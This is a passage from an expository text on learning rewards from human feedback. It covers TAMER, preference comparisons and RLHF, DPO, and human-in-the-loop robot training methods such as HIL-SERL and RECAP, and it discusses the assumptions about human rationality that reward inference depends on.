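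Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, whereas most other learning systems in the comparison had learned almost nothing. But TAMER's agents stayed at about that level, while the best automatic method cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't teach the agent any more.

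Nineteen people also trained a simulated car to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. Their agents beat an automatic learner for the first five attempts and did about as well as it after that. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

TAMER thus deals with sparse and delayed rewards, and it also specifies the goal, since only the trainer's ratings determine what the agent tries to do. The outcome is still delayed, however, so the trainer has to foresee it. That is easy with a falling Tetris piece and much harder with a dose of vasopressor, because expert doctors disagree about its effect on survival. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed or hidden results to future work. Their sequel, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), paired the trainer's feedback with a coded reward,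 so that the person could guide the agent while the reward defined the goal.

### Comparing two attempts

People find it hard to give absolute scores consistently. Someone who gives a clumsy first attempt 6 out of 10 may later have to give a far better one only 7. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They showed a person two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't be compared.

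From the answers, a neural network learns a reward r̂ for each step. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. The network's prediction of the person's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Statisticians know this as the *Bradley–Terry model*, and it resembles the rating system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each comparison is

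loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

If the person calls the clips equal, each choice counts for half. If the person can't compare them, the algorithm discards the pair.

If clip A has a predicted total reward of 2 and clip B has 1, the model gives a probability of e²/(e² + e), or 73%, that the person will prefer A. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the totals slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the totals in the other direction, nearly three times as strongly. Over many comparisons, the network learns to give high rewards to whatever the preferred clips have in common.

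A careless answer could badly distort training under this formula. If the two clips' totals differ by 10, clicking on the wrong clip gives a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability of choosing either clip at 5% or more, so the loss never exceeds about 3.

The full system runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
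2. The system cuts the agent's behaviour into clips and sends pairs of them to a person, choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, although no reward for backflips existed. The researchers themselves compared clips, and after 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. With 800 comparisons, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. The evidence for both results is video, because there was no written reward to measure them against.

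Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that do have a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the agent learned substantially in most with 5,500 comparisons, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with real people come from a single training run per task, so small differences between tasks mean little.

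An agent may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could rate. The reward model saves human time because it learns from a sample of human feedback and can then score every step. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For an Atari game, they estimated the cost at about $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

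Comparisons mainly address rewards that are hard to specify, because the person's choices specify the goal. But those choices can also guide the agent towards the goal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely passes another car by luck, so it learned little from the true score. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with the same type of algorithm. This is a form of reward shaping, and it has the same risk. If people prefer clips for showing progress rather than success, the reward model learns to reward progress for its own sake.

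The timing of the questions matters too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start (using answers generated from the true reward), the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on clumsy early play, so it was unreliable about anything else. Asking throughout training lets people judge the new behaviour that the reward model has encouraged.

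Choices between clips also show little about how much worse one outcome is than another when the gap is large. If a person always prefers a parked car to a crash, their choices fit a crash penalty of 100 as well as one of a million. To narrow the penalty down, people would have to judge harder trade-offs, such as one crash against thousands of completed trips.

### Every form of feedback as a choice

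The formulas for taxi routes and for video clips are nearly the same. Each gives an option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and only the set of options differs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this resemblance into a general account. They treat anything a person does as a choice c from a set of options C, and add a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of the choice is then

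P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. This is the *noisy-rational* model. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Different kinds of feedback fit the formula as follows:

| What the person does | Options the person had | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two attempts | The two attempts | The chosen attempt is better |
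| Demonstrates the task | Every path the person could have taken | The demonstrated path is at least as good as the rest |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The path that results from this push is better than those from other pushes |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |
| Rates an attempt | "Good" or "bad" | The attempt was better or worse than the person expected |
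| Writes a reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training is better than the alternatives |

The last row is inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence.

The account lets a robot learn about its owner's preferences from being switched off, even if the owner only meant to stop it. Suppose a robot is about to cut across a rug, and thinks it equally likely that its owner minds and doesn't mind. Stopping is worth 0 either way. Carrying on is worth −3 if the owner minds and +1 if not, and β is 1. An owner who minds would press the off switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%, and one who doesn't would press it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the owner presses it, the robot can use Bayes' rule to raise its probability that the owner minds from 50% to 78%.

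If pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities, whatever their types. It can also work out which type to ask for next. A comparison can supply at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration chosen from 1,000 distinct paths can supply up to about ten. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, it was best to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine adjustment. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues had already combined the two in 2018. They used demonstrations to train the agent before reinforcement learning began, then added them to the comparisons on the assumption that a person's attempt is always better than the agent's.

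The account also shows that methods differ in how they interpret a rating. TAMER treats it as a direct label on an action, while Jeon and colleagues treat it as a comparison between the attempt and what the person expected. On their interpretation, the same attempt could be rated "good" at first and "bad" after the robot has improved. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards in this way, and designed TAMER to keep updating its predictions as those standards change.

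The reward an algorithm infers from a person's choice depends heavily on what other options the person had, which the algorithm usually has to guess. For example, a person might guide a robot arm around a table the long way because the short way would strain their wrist. If the algorithm assumes the person could have taken any path, it concludes that the long way is better. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

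### From video clips to language models

A good summary, like a backflip, is easier to recognise than to define. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise articles. People picked the best of four pieces of text, rather than the better of two video clips. The following year, OpenAI trained a model to summarise online posts, and people preferred its summaries to ones written by humans.

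In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made this a general method for training assistants. People first wrote good replies to a range of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. A ranking of four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with much the same procedure, which researchers call *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

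The reward model gives every reply a graded score, so the reward is not sparse. But each score covers the whole reply, so it is still hard to tell which parts raised or lowered the score.

Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, a method from 2023, puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. In place of the reward for a reply y, it uses

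λ log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives the reply, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, and λ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Raising the probability of preferred replies and lowering that of rejected ones then reduces the loss directly, with no reinforcement learning loop. The judgement that goes in is still a person's choice between two replies.

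By 2026, comparisons were one source of reward among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers rewards from preferences as well as objectives based on a *verifier*, typically a program that checks the answer. Developers use verifiable rewards for much of the training in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can determine whether the work is correct. They rely on comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. Language models now make many of those comparisons in place of people.

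## How much does human help achieve on real machines?

The clearest evidence from physical robots comes from HIL-SERL, the system that learned to insert the memory card. Luo and colleagues used it to train 12 skills, such as fitting a car dashboard with two arms, threading a timing belt onto pulleys, flipping an object in a pan and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. They then removed parts of the human help to see how much each contributed.

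Most skills use the same set-up as the memory card task. A classifier gives a yes-or-no reward, and an operator takes over when the arm gets stuck. Collecting the classifier's examples takes about five minutes. Before training, the operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, or at most five minutes of motion. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, so this small amount of human data continues to influence training as the robot gathers more of its own experience.

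Eleven of the skills took between one and two and a half hours to train, and the timing belt took six. Each skill then succeeded in all 100 test attempts. A robot that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests, so the true failure rates are probably low but may not be zero.

### Taking the help away

Luo and colleagues removed the demonstrations and corrections on three of the skills:

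| Skill | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting the dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 49% | 100% |

The robots with no corrections had about ten times as many demonstrations as the full system usually gets. The extra demonstrations could not replace corrections on the first two skills, where the arm has to keep reacting to contact and small errors lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. On flipping, corrections did not raise the success rate. A flip takes less than four seconds, and Luo and colleagues describe intervening in it as difficult and undesirable. They trained the Jenga skill with 30 demonstrations and no corrections.

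The experiment did not test corrections without demonstrations, so it can't show whether demonstrations are still needed when an operator is ready to step in.

### How a learner can beat its teacher

Luo and colleagues also trained robots to imitate people, using a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over. These robots had as many practice attempts as those trained with HIL-SERL, and about as many corrections. For flipping and Jenga, where corrections were impractical, the robots instead copied 200 demonstrations and 50 demonstrations respectively. Across the 12 skills, imitation succeeded in 49.7% of tests on average, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. Imitation did nearly as well as HIL-SERL at pushing a cable into a clip (95%) but almost always failed with the timing belt (2%).

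A robot trained only to imitate also copies the operator's hesitations and detours, whereas HIL-SERL learns from the results of its movements. Its training also favors speed, unlike imitation, because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. HIL-SERL inserted the memory card in 4.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for imitation. Averaged over the timed skills, HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds and imitation 9.6.

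Value estimates also let the robot combine a good approach from one attempt with a good insertion from another, even if no person performed the two together. Practice then teaches it to recover from its own errors. When the researchers forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again and continued. With enough extra corrections, the imitating robots might have caught up, but the researchers did not test this.

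### An easy goal and a harder one

The robot could surpass its teachers because it had a good measure of success, which came from an accurate classifier or, for Jenga, from a person who marked each attempt when it ended. Even the robots that scored 0% had this reward, so the experiment varied only the guidance. It shows that people can solve the exploration problem when the goal is easy to recognise. It provides much less evidence about goals such as good driving, where people would also have to define success.

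In a later test by Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), reported in *Res-HIL*, robots had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of tests it pushed the lid straight through. A reward based only on whether the lid was in place would count those attempts as successes despite the risk of damage.

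Their own system, Res-HIL, followed the correct order in every test. It stays closer to the human demonstrations, which may have shown it the order, a part of the goal that can't be seen from the lid's final position. If so, the demonstrations helped specify the task as well as guide the robot.

### Learning more from each correction

When an operator rescues a failing attempt, the final reward also credits the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Suppose a robot grasps a part badly, the operator takes over, and the part is in place 40 steps after the bad grasp. With a discount factor of 0.98, the bad grasp is credited with about 45% of the final reward.

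Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, modified HIL-SERL to remove this unearned credit. Their method, PACT, first trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is done. A drop in this estimate before a takeover marks where the attempt began to go wrong. PACT then treats the takeover as a comparison between the operator's first action and the action the policy would have taken, so nobody has to be asked which is better. If the policy's action has the higher estimated value, PACT subtracts the difference from the value targets for the bad stretch, with the largest deductions near its end. It also trains the policy directly towards the operator's action.

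On five tasks, PACT raised average success from 58.0% under HIL-SERL to 82.5%. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. If the arm was moving throughout, operators spent about 40 minutes per task steering under HIL-SERL and 24 under PACT. They also had to watch for the rest of the training time.

HIL-SERL's 58% success rate in this comparison is far below the 100% that its inventors reported. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, it succeeded in 10% of tests after more than two hours of training. Iavorskaia and colleagues had success rates of 100% and 94% with it on two peg-insertion tasks but 0% on two versions of a cable task. The robots, tasks and training times all differed, so the original results show what the method can do in a well-prepared setting, and a new user should not expect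 to match them.

Res-HIL makes the learning problem smaller. It first trains a policy to copy 20 demonstrations, then freezes it and trains a second network to adjust its actions:

action = copied action + learned adjustment

The adjustments start at zero, so the robot begins with the skill it learned from the demonstrations. When the operator takes over, the difference between the operator's action and the copied action becomes a training target for the second network. The three steps before a takeover also receive a small penalty. This penalty isn't potential-based, so it could in principle change which policy is best, but it totals at most about 0.2 per attempt, while success earns 10.

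After training, Res-HIL succeeded in 88% to 100% of tests on each of five tasks, while policies that copied 100 demonstrations succeeded in 60% to 92%. On the easiest task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without direct training on the human actions, it reached only 20% after 30 minutes.

The extra success required little extra human time. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. If 20 demonstrations take a fifth as long, Res-HIL required 26 to 57 minutes of a person's time, including 20 to 45 minutes of supervised training.

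### Training without a live operator

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) relied on demonstrations and practice instead of live corrections. They trained policies to imitate people, then repeatedly let the robots practise and retrained the policies on the stored attempts. A short final period of reinforcement learning during practice fixed the remaining failures. Average success on eight tasks, including folding boxes and juicing oranges, rose from 67.8% with the better of two imitation methods to 91.8% after retraining on the stored attempts, and to 100% at the end (1,000 out of 1,000 tests).

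The robot was also faster than the expert who had demonstrated the task. It pushed a T-shaped block into position 20 times in the time the expert took to do it 17 times.

People spent 12.5 hours giving demonstrations, or about 1.8 hours per task if the two juicing tasks count as one. That was 13% of the 97 hours of data collection. Lei and colleagues describe the rest as autonomous, but on seven of the eight tasks a person pressed a key to mark each success. Resetting the workspace also remained a bottleneck. Their robots practised for about 12 hours per task, compared with one to two and a half hours in total for most HIL-SERL skills. The tasks differ too much to compare closely, but the main benefit of human corrections may be that they save robot time.

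Liu et al., who argue that constant human watching doesn't scale, had a program make the corrections. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration and works as follows:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the program moves it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards.
2. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
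3. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening.

AutoSERL succeeded 50 times out of 50 on each of the six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL also succeeded 50 times out of 50 but took longer on three tasks, the same time on two and slightly less on one. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no interventions never succeeded on four of the tasks in the time AutoSERL needed.

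The learned path for inserting a plug took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. Stopping the interventions eventually matters because a program that keeps pulling the robot back to an imperfect path can prevent it from finding a better one. On a drawer-opening task, performance rose and then fell when the interventions never stopped.

A program given only one path can thus replace an operator's corrections, at least on simple tasks. All six tasks involved one held object and one target, and the main tests always began from the same position. Liu et al. acknowledge that a single path gives too little information when a task can go wrong in many ways. People still labelled every attempt as a success or failure.

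### The cost in human time

The time a person spends steering is only part of the cost, since someone may also have to watch, mark successes or reset the scene:

| System | Demonstrations | Practice that may need a person present |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | 20–30 per skill, at most about 5 minutes of motion | 1–2.5 hours for most skills, 6 for the timing belt |
| PACT (Liu and colleagues) | 20 per task | About an hour per task on average |
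| Res-HIL (Iavorskaia and colleagues) | 20 per task, about 6–12 minutes | 20–45 minutes per task |
| RL-100 (Lei and colleagues) | 12.5 hours for eight tasks | Up to 85 hours for eight tasks |
| AutoSERL (Liu et al.) | One per task | 8–45 minutes per task |

An hour or two of supervision is not much for a skill that a factory will use thousands of times. But HIL-SERL learns each skill from scratch, so 100 skills at two hours each would take 200 hours. Luo and colleagues also varied the starting conditions only slightly (the memory card began within a few centimetres of the same position) and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings. More variety would require longer training.

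### Corrections to robots at work

Companies can spread this burden by training one general policy and improving it with experience from many robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that take images and written instructions as input, finds that reinforcement learning on data from deployed robots has recently become practical at scale.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence starts with a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 20,000 hours would take one person ten years of full-time work. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then improves the policy with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, an operator sometimes takes over, and people label the result as a success or failure. From these labels, a network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

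RECAP uses the predictions to mark each action as better ("positive") or worse than a set threshold. The policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. During deployment, engineers set that input to "positive" to elicit better actions. RECAP automatically marks every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues say that even experts can't guarantee consistently good corrections.

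RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Each round of training on the boxes used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. An attempt could last ten minutes, so the supervised ones could take up to 60 hours per round. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and helping the robot explore, but not for subtler qualities such as speed, which the robot had to learn from its own results.

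In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the robot maker AgiBot trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. The policy learned from the robots' own attempts, occasional human takeovers and a reward of 1 for success. After a few hours of practice, it succeeded in 95% of attempts on average across eight tasks, which included restocking groceries and brewing tea. *SOP* (2026), on an earlier system for training robot fleets, reports that correcting the current policy as it runs helps substantially more than adding data recorded beforehand. This agrees with the HIL-SERL result that 200 demonstrations couldn't replace corrections on the harder skills.

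Some systems learn from human takeovers without any reward, so the takeovers also have to define the goal. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a robot learns during its working session from its own actions and the operator's, which are labelled to tell them apart. On a bit-insertion task, the share of human control fell during the session.

Other developers are trying to stop collecting new corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots improve a shared policy from their own attempts. Success on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Training without an operator's corrections still requires telling good attempts from bad ones. *SOP* proposes using learned reward models, or large pretrained models that recognise success, to reduce the human work this takes.

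## What must be true of people for this to work?

A person who marks a memory card as inserted or not inserted is reporting a fact that someone else can check. Where people define a goal that nobody can check independently, an algorithm has to work backwards from what they do to what they want. To do that, it needs assumptions about people. Methods that learn goals from human input generally rely on six:

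1. People have settled preferences, which stay the same however somebody asks about them.
2. They see everything that matters about the behaviour they judge.
3. They can foresee its later consequences.
4. They make mistakes at random and not in a pattern.
5. They give feedback in the way the algorithm's choice model says.
6. They speak for everyone affected.

None of these is exactly true of anyone, so a lot depends on how much damage each failure does.

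### Unsettled preferences and partial views

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) collects evidence against the assumption that people have settled preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. In surveys, the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. When experimenters argued for one answer to a puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. An algorithm trained on their first answers would learn a different reward from one trained on their second, and collecting more answers of either kind wouldn't show which reward is right.

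The second assumption fails whenever something important happens out of sight. In the lid-fitting task, for example, someone who saw only the final position would approve the attempts that put the parts at risk, and a reward model trained on those approvals would not learn to penalise the risk.

### Foreseeing a late outcome

When an outcome is months away, someone who rates a decision within minutes has to predict it.

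In the earlier hospital example, detecting the better dose from survival alone took about 12,500 patients on each dose. If doctors pick the better dose 55% of the time, about 400 independent comparisons are enough to detect their preference with the same confidence. But if a mistaken belief leads them to pick the worse dose 55% of the time, 400 comparisons will support the wrong answer just as strongly. Collecting more ratings would not correct the error, because none of them depends on what happens to a patient.

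The longer the reward is delayed, the more the learner needs early feedback, but the harder it is for people to give it well.

### What a choice reveals

For two options with rewards R_A and R_B, the noisy-rational model gives

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

where β is the consistency parameter. Solving for the difference between the rewards gives

R_A − R_B = (1/β) × ln[P(A) / (1 − P(A))]

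If a person picks A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. The gap is therefore 1.10 if β is 1, but only 0.22 if β is 5:

| How often the person picks A | Reward gap if β = 1 | Reward gap if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.92 |

From a person's choices, the algorithm can infer only the gap in reward between the options multiplied by β, which measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher reward. This does no harm if the person is equally consistent about everything and the algorithm has plenty of data, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

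How consistently people choose does matter when it varies between kinds of comparison. Suppose passengers pick the faster of two rides 75% of the time, and the smoother of two rides just as often. They can read speed off a clock, so their consistency, β, is 5, but they judge smoothness from memory, so β is 1. The difference in smoothness then matters five times as much to them as the difference in speed. An algorithm that uses one β for both would give the two differences equal weight.

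With little data, a wrong β can do harm even if consistency doesn't vary. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it. They proved that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

Suppose the true rewards of two options differ by 2 and the person clicks on the worse one. Under the true reward, this mistake has a probability of 12% if β is 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5, so with the higher β the algorithm treats the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. If the rival explanation is a reward that rates the two options as equal, three correct choices are enough to outweigh the mistake when β is 1, but it takes 14 when β is 5. If the person never makes a mistake,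 a low β still leaves the true reward among the best explanations.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried to measure β in simulated grid worlds. They gave a simulated person four known rewards to pursue, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and calculated the β that best fitted that feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value led to much better inferences about a new reward than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

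They also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was particularly helpful when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations when the person was consistent, but more from comparisons when the person was erratic. Starting with demonstrations and adding comparisons later is therefore not always best.

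β describes random mistakes, and many human mistakes follow a pattern. Fitting β still helped when simulated people were short-sighted, and when they cared too much about the most intense moment. It did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen. The fitting also depends on an assumption of its own, that people who are told to pursue a known reward really do so.

### Why behaviour can't settle what someone wants

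Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that drops the noisy-rational model cannot learn from behaviour both what people want and how they go wrong unless it makes other assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who has watched the person in every possible situation knows the policy π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

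p(R) = π

For any such pair there is a mirror image. Define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always takes the worst action for its reward. A rational person who wants to reach a charger takes the same steps as an anti-rational person who wants to stay away from it. A helpful assistant should bring the first person closer to the charger and keep the second away.

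Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants to win the money and the odds favour her. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence suggests he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action.

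An observer could watch what a real Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But that helps only if the observer already assumes she is fairly sensible about getting what she wants. Demonstrations in new rooms can help with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but no number of them is enough when the planner is also unknown.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this rule, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. The mirror image's program is about as long as the original's, because it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and copies whatever the person does. Another gives a reward of 1 for each thing the person does, so the person never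 makes a mistake.

They propose adding *normative assumptions*, which define what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational behaviour. These can't come from observation alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Examining how a person reaches a decision could also help. If Alice reasons about the probabilities of the cards, she wants the money, provided the observer has understood her reasoning correctly.

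Critics have questioned the argument about simplicity, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might itself work out what the person wants and then how that person would pursue it. In that case, the true pair would be as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think the true pair is more complicated, such as the detail needed to say how strongly each bias affects each decision, but they present this as a conjecture.

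Critics also point out that anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a physical theory, yet favouring simpler theories still works well in physics. If the minus signs add ten bits to a program, the usual way of weighting theories by simplicity favours the version without them by about 1,000 to 1. However, that margin depends on the programming language, and no observation can widen it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* adds that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. Preferences are different because, as *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains, we look for them in order to satisfy them, not just to predict behaviour.

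Learning from people can still work despite this result. The noisy-rational model makes a normative assumption that people choose better options more often, which rules out the anti-rational model, in which they choose worse options more often. This assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time. But a good fit to their behaviour can't confirm it, because an anti-rational model with the opposite reward could fit equally well.

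### When the model of the person is wrong

Every usable model of people will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors matter when the learner has unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if the learner still infers a reward that has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter definition, ranks all policies in the same order.

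A model that assumes perfect behaviour isn't robust to any error. The noisy-rational model is much more robust, and still finds the best policies if the person follows a quite different rule, as long as the best action in each situation is always the most likely one. It can still rank all policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. A wrong β is harmless here because the data is unlimited, but it made Ghosal's learners do much worse because they had only five pieces of feedback.

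None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.8 can have a reward of 1 now or a larger one nine steps later. They will turn down any later reward below 7.5. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer from the refusal that the later reward is worth less than 1.1, treating impatience as a lack of interest. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because designers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

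Their test is strict because it counts a reward as wrong if its best policies differ at all from those of the true reward. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the errors and concluded that a very mild mistake in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, came to a more hopeful view, although they began with a similar warning. They measured the gap between a model and a real person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For tasks with continuous actions, they proved that however small a limit is set on this gap, there is a possible person within the limit for whom the squared error in the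 inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only in a tiny range around each action in the data. Because the ranges are so narrow, these differences hardly affect the person's overall behaviour, but they completely change what the recorded actions imply. Real people are unlikely to have biases that coincide so exactly with the data.

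Hong and colleagues then proved that the damage is limited if both the person and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for an option never makes the person less likely to choose it over another. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under this condition,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

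where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The condition sounds mild, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

For a short-sighted person, they also proved that the KL divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ_model − γ_person| / [(1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_person)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, a person's γ of 0.9 and a model's γ of 0.99, this limit is 720, which is far too loose to be reassuring. The theorem shows that errors can't jump suddenly, but it doesn't show that they are small.

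The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong landing position. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers brought the assumed model closer to how people really flew. But the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's horizontal position, which leaves much less room for confusion than a reward for good driving. The analysis also assumes that correctly modelled behaviour is consistent with only one reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

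An accurate model of someone's irrationality can even be an advantage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who departed from perfect rationality in eight ways, including random noise, short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. In small random tasks, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the algorithm knew exactly how the person went wrong.

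In one of their driving simulations, a car had to merge between two others, and its driver had one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, but their mistakes depended on their reward. Those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. That difference supplied about one of the two bits needed to tell the four rewards apart.

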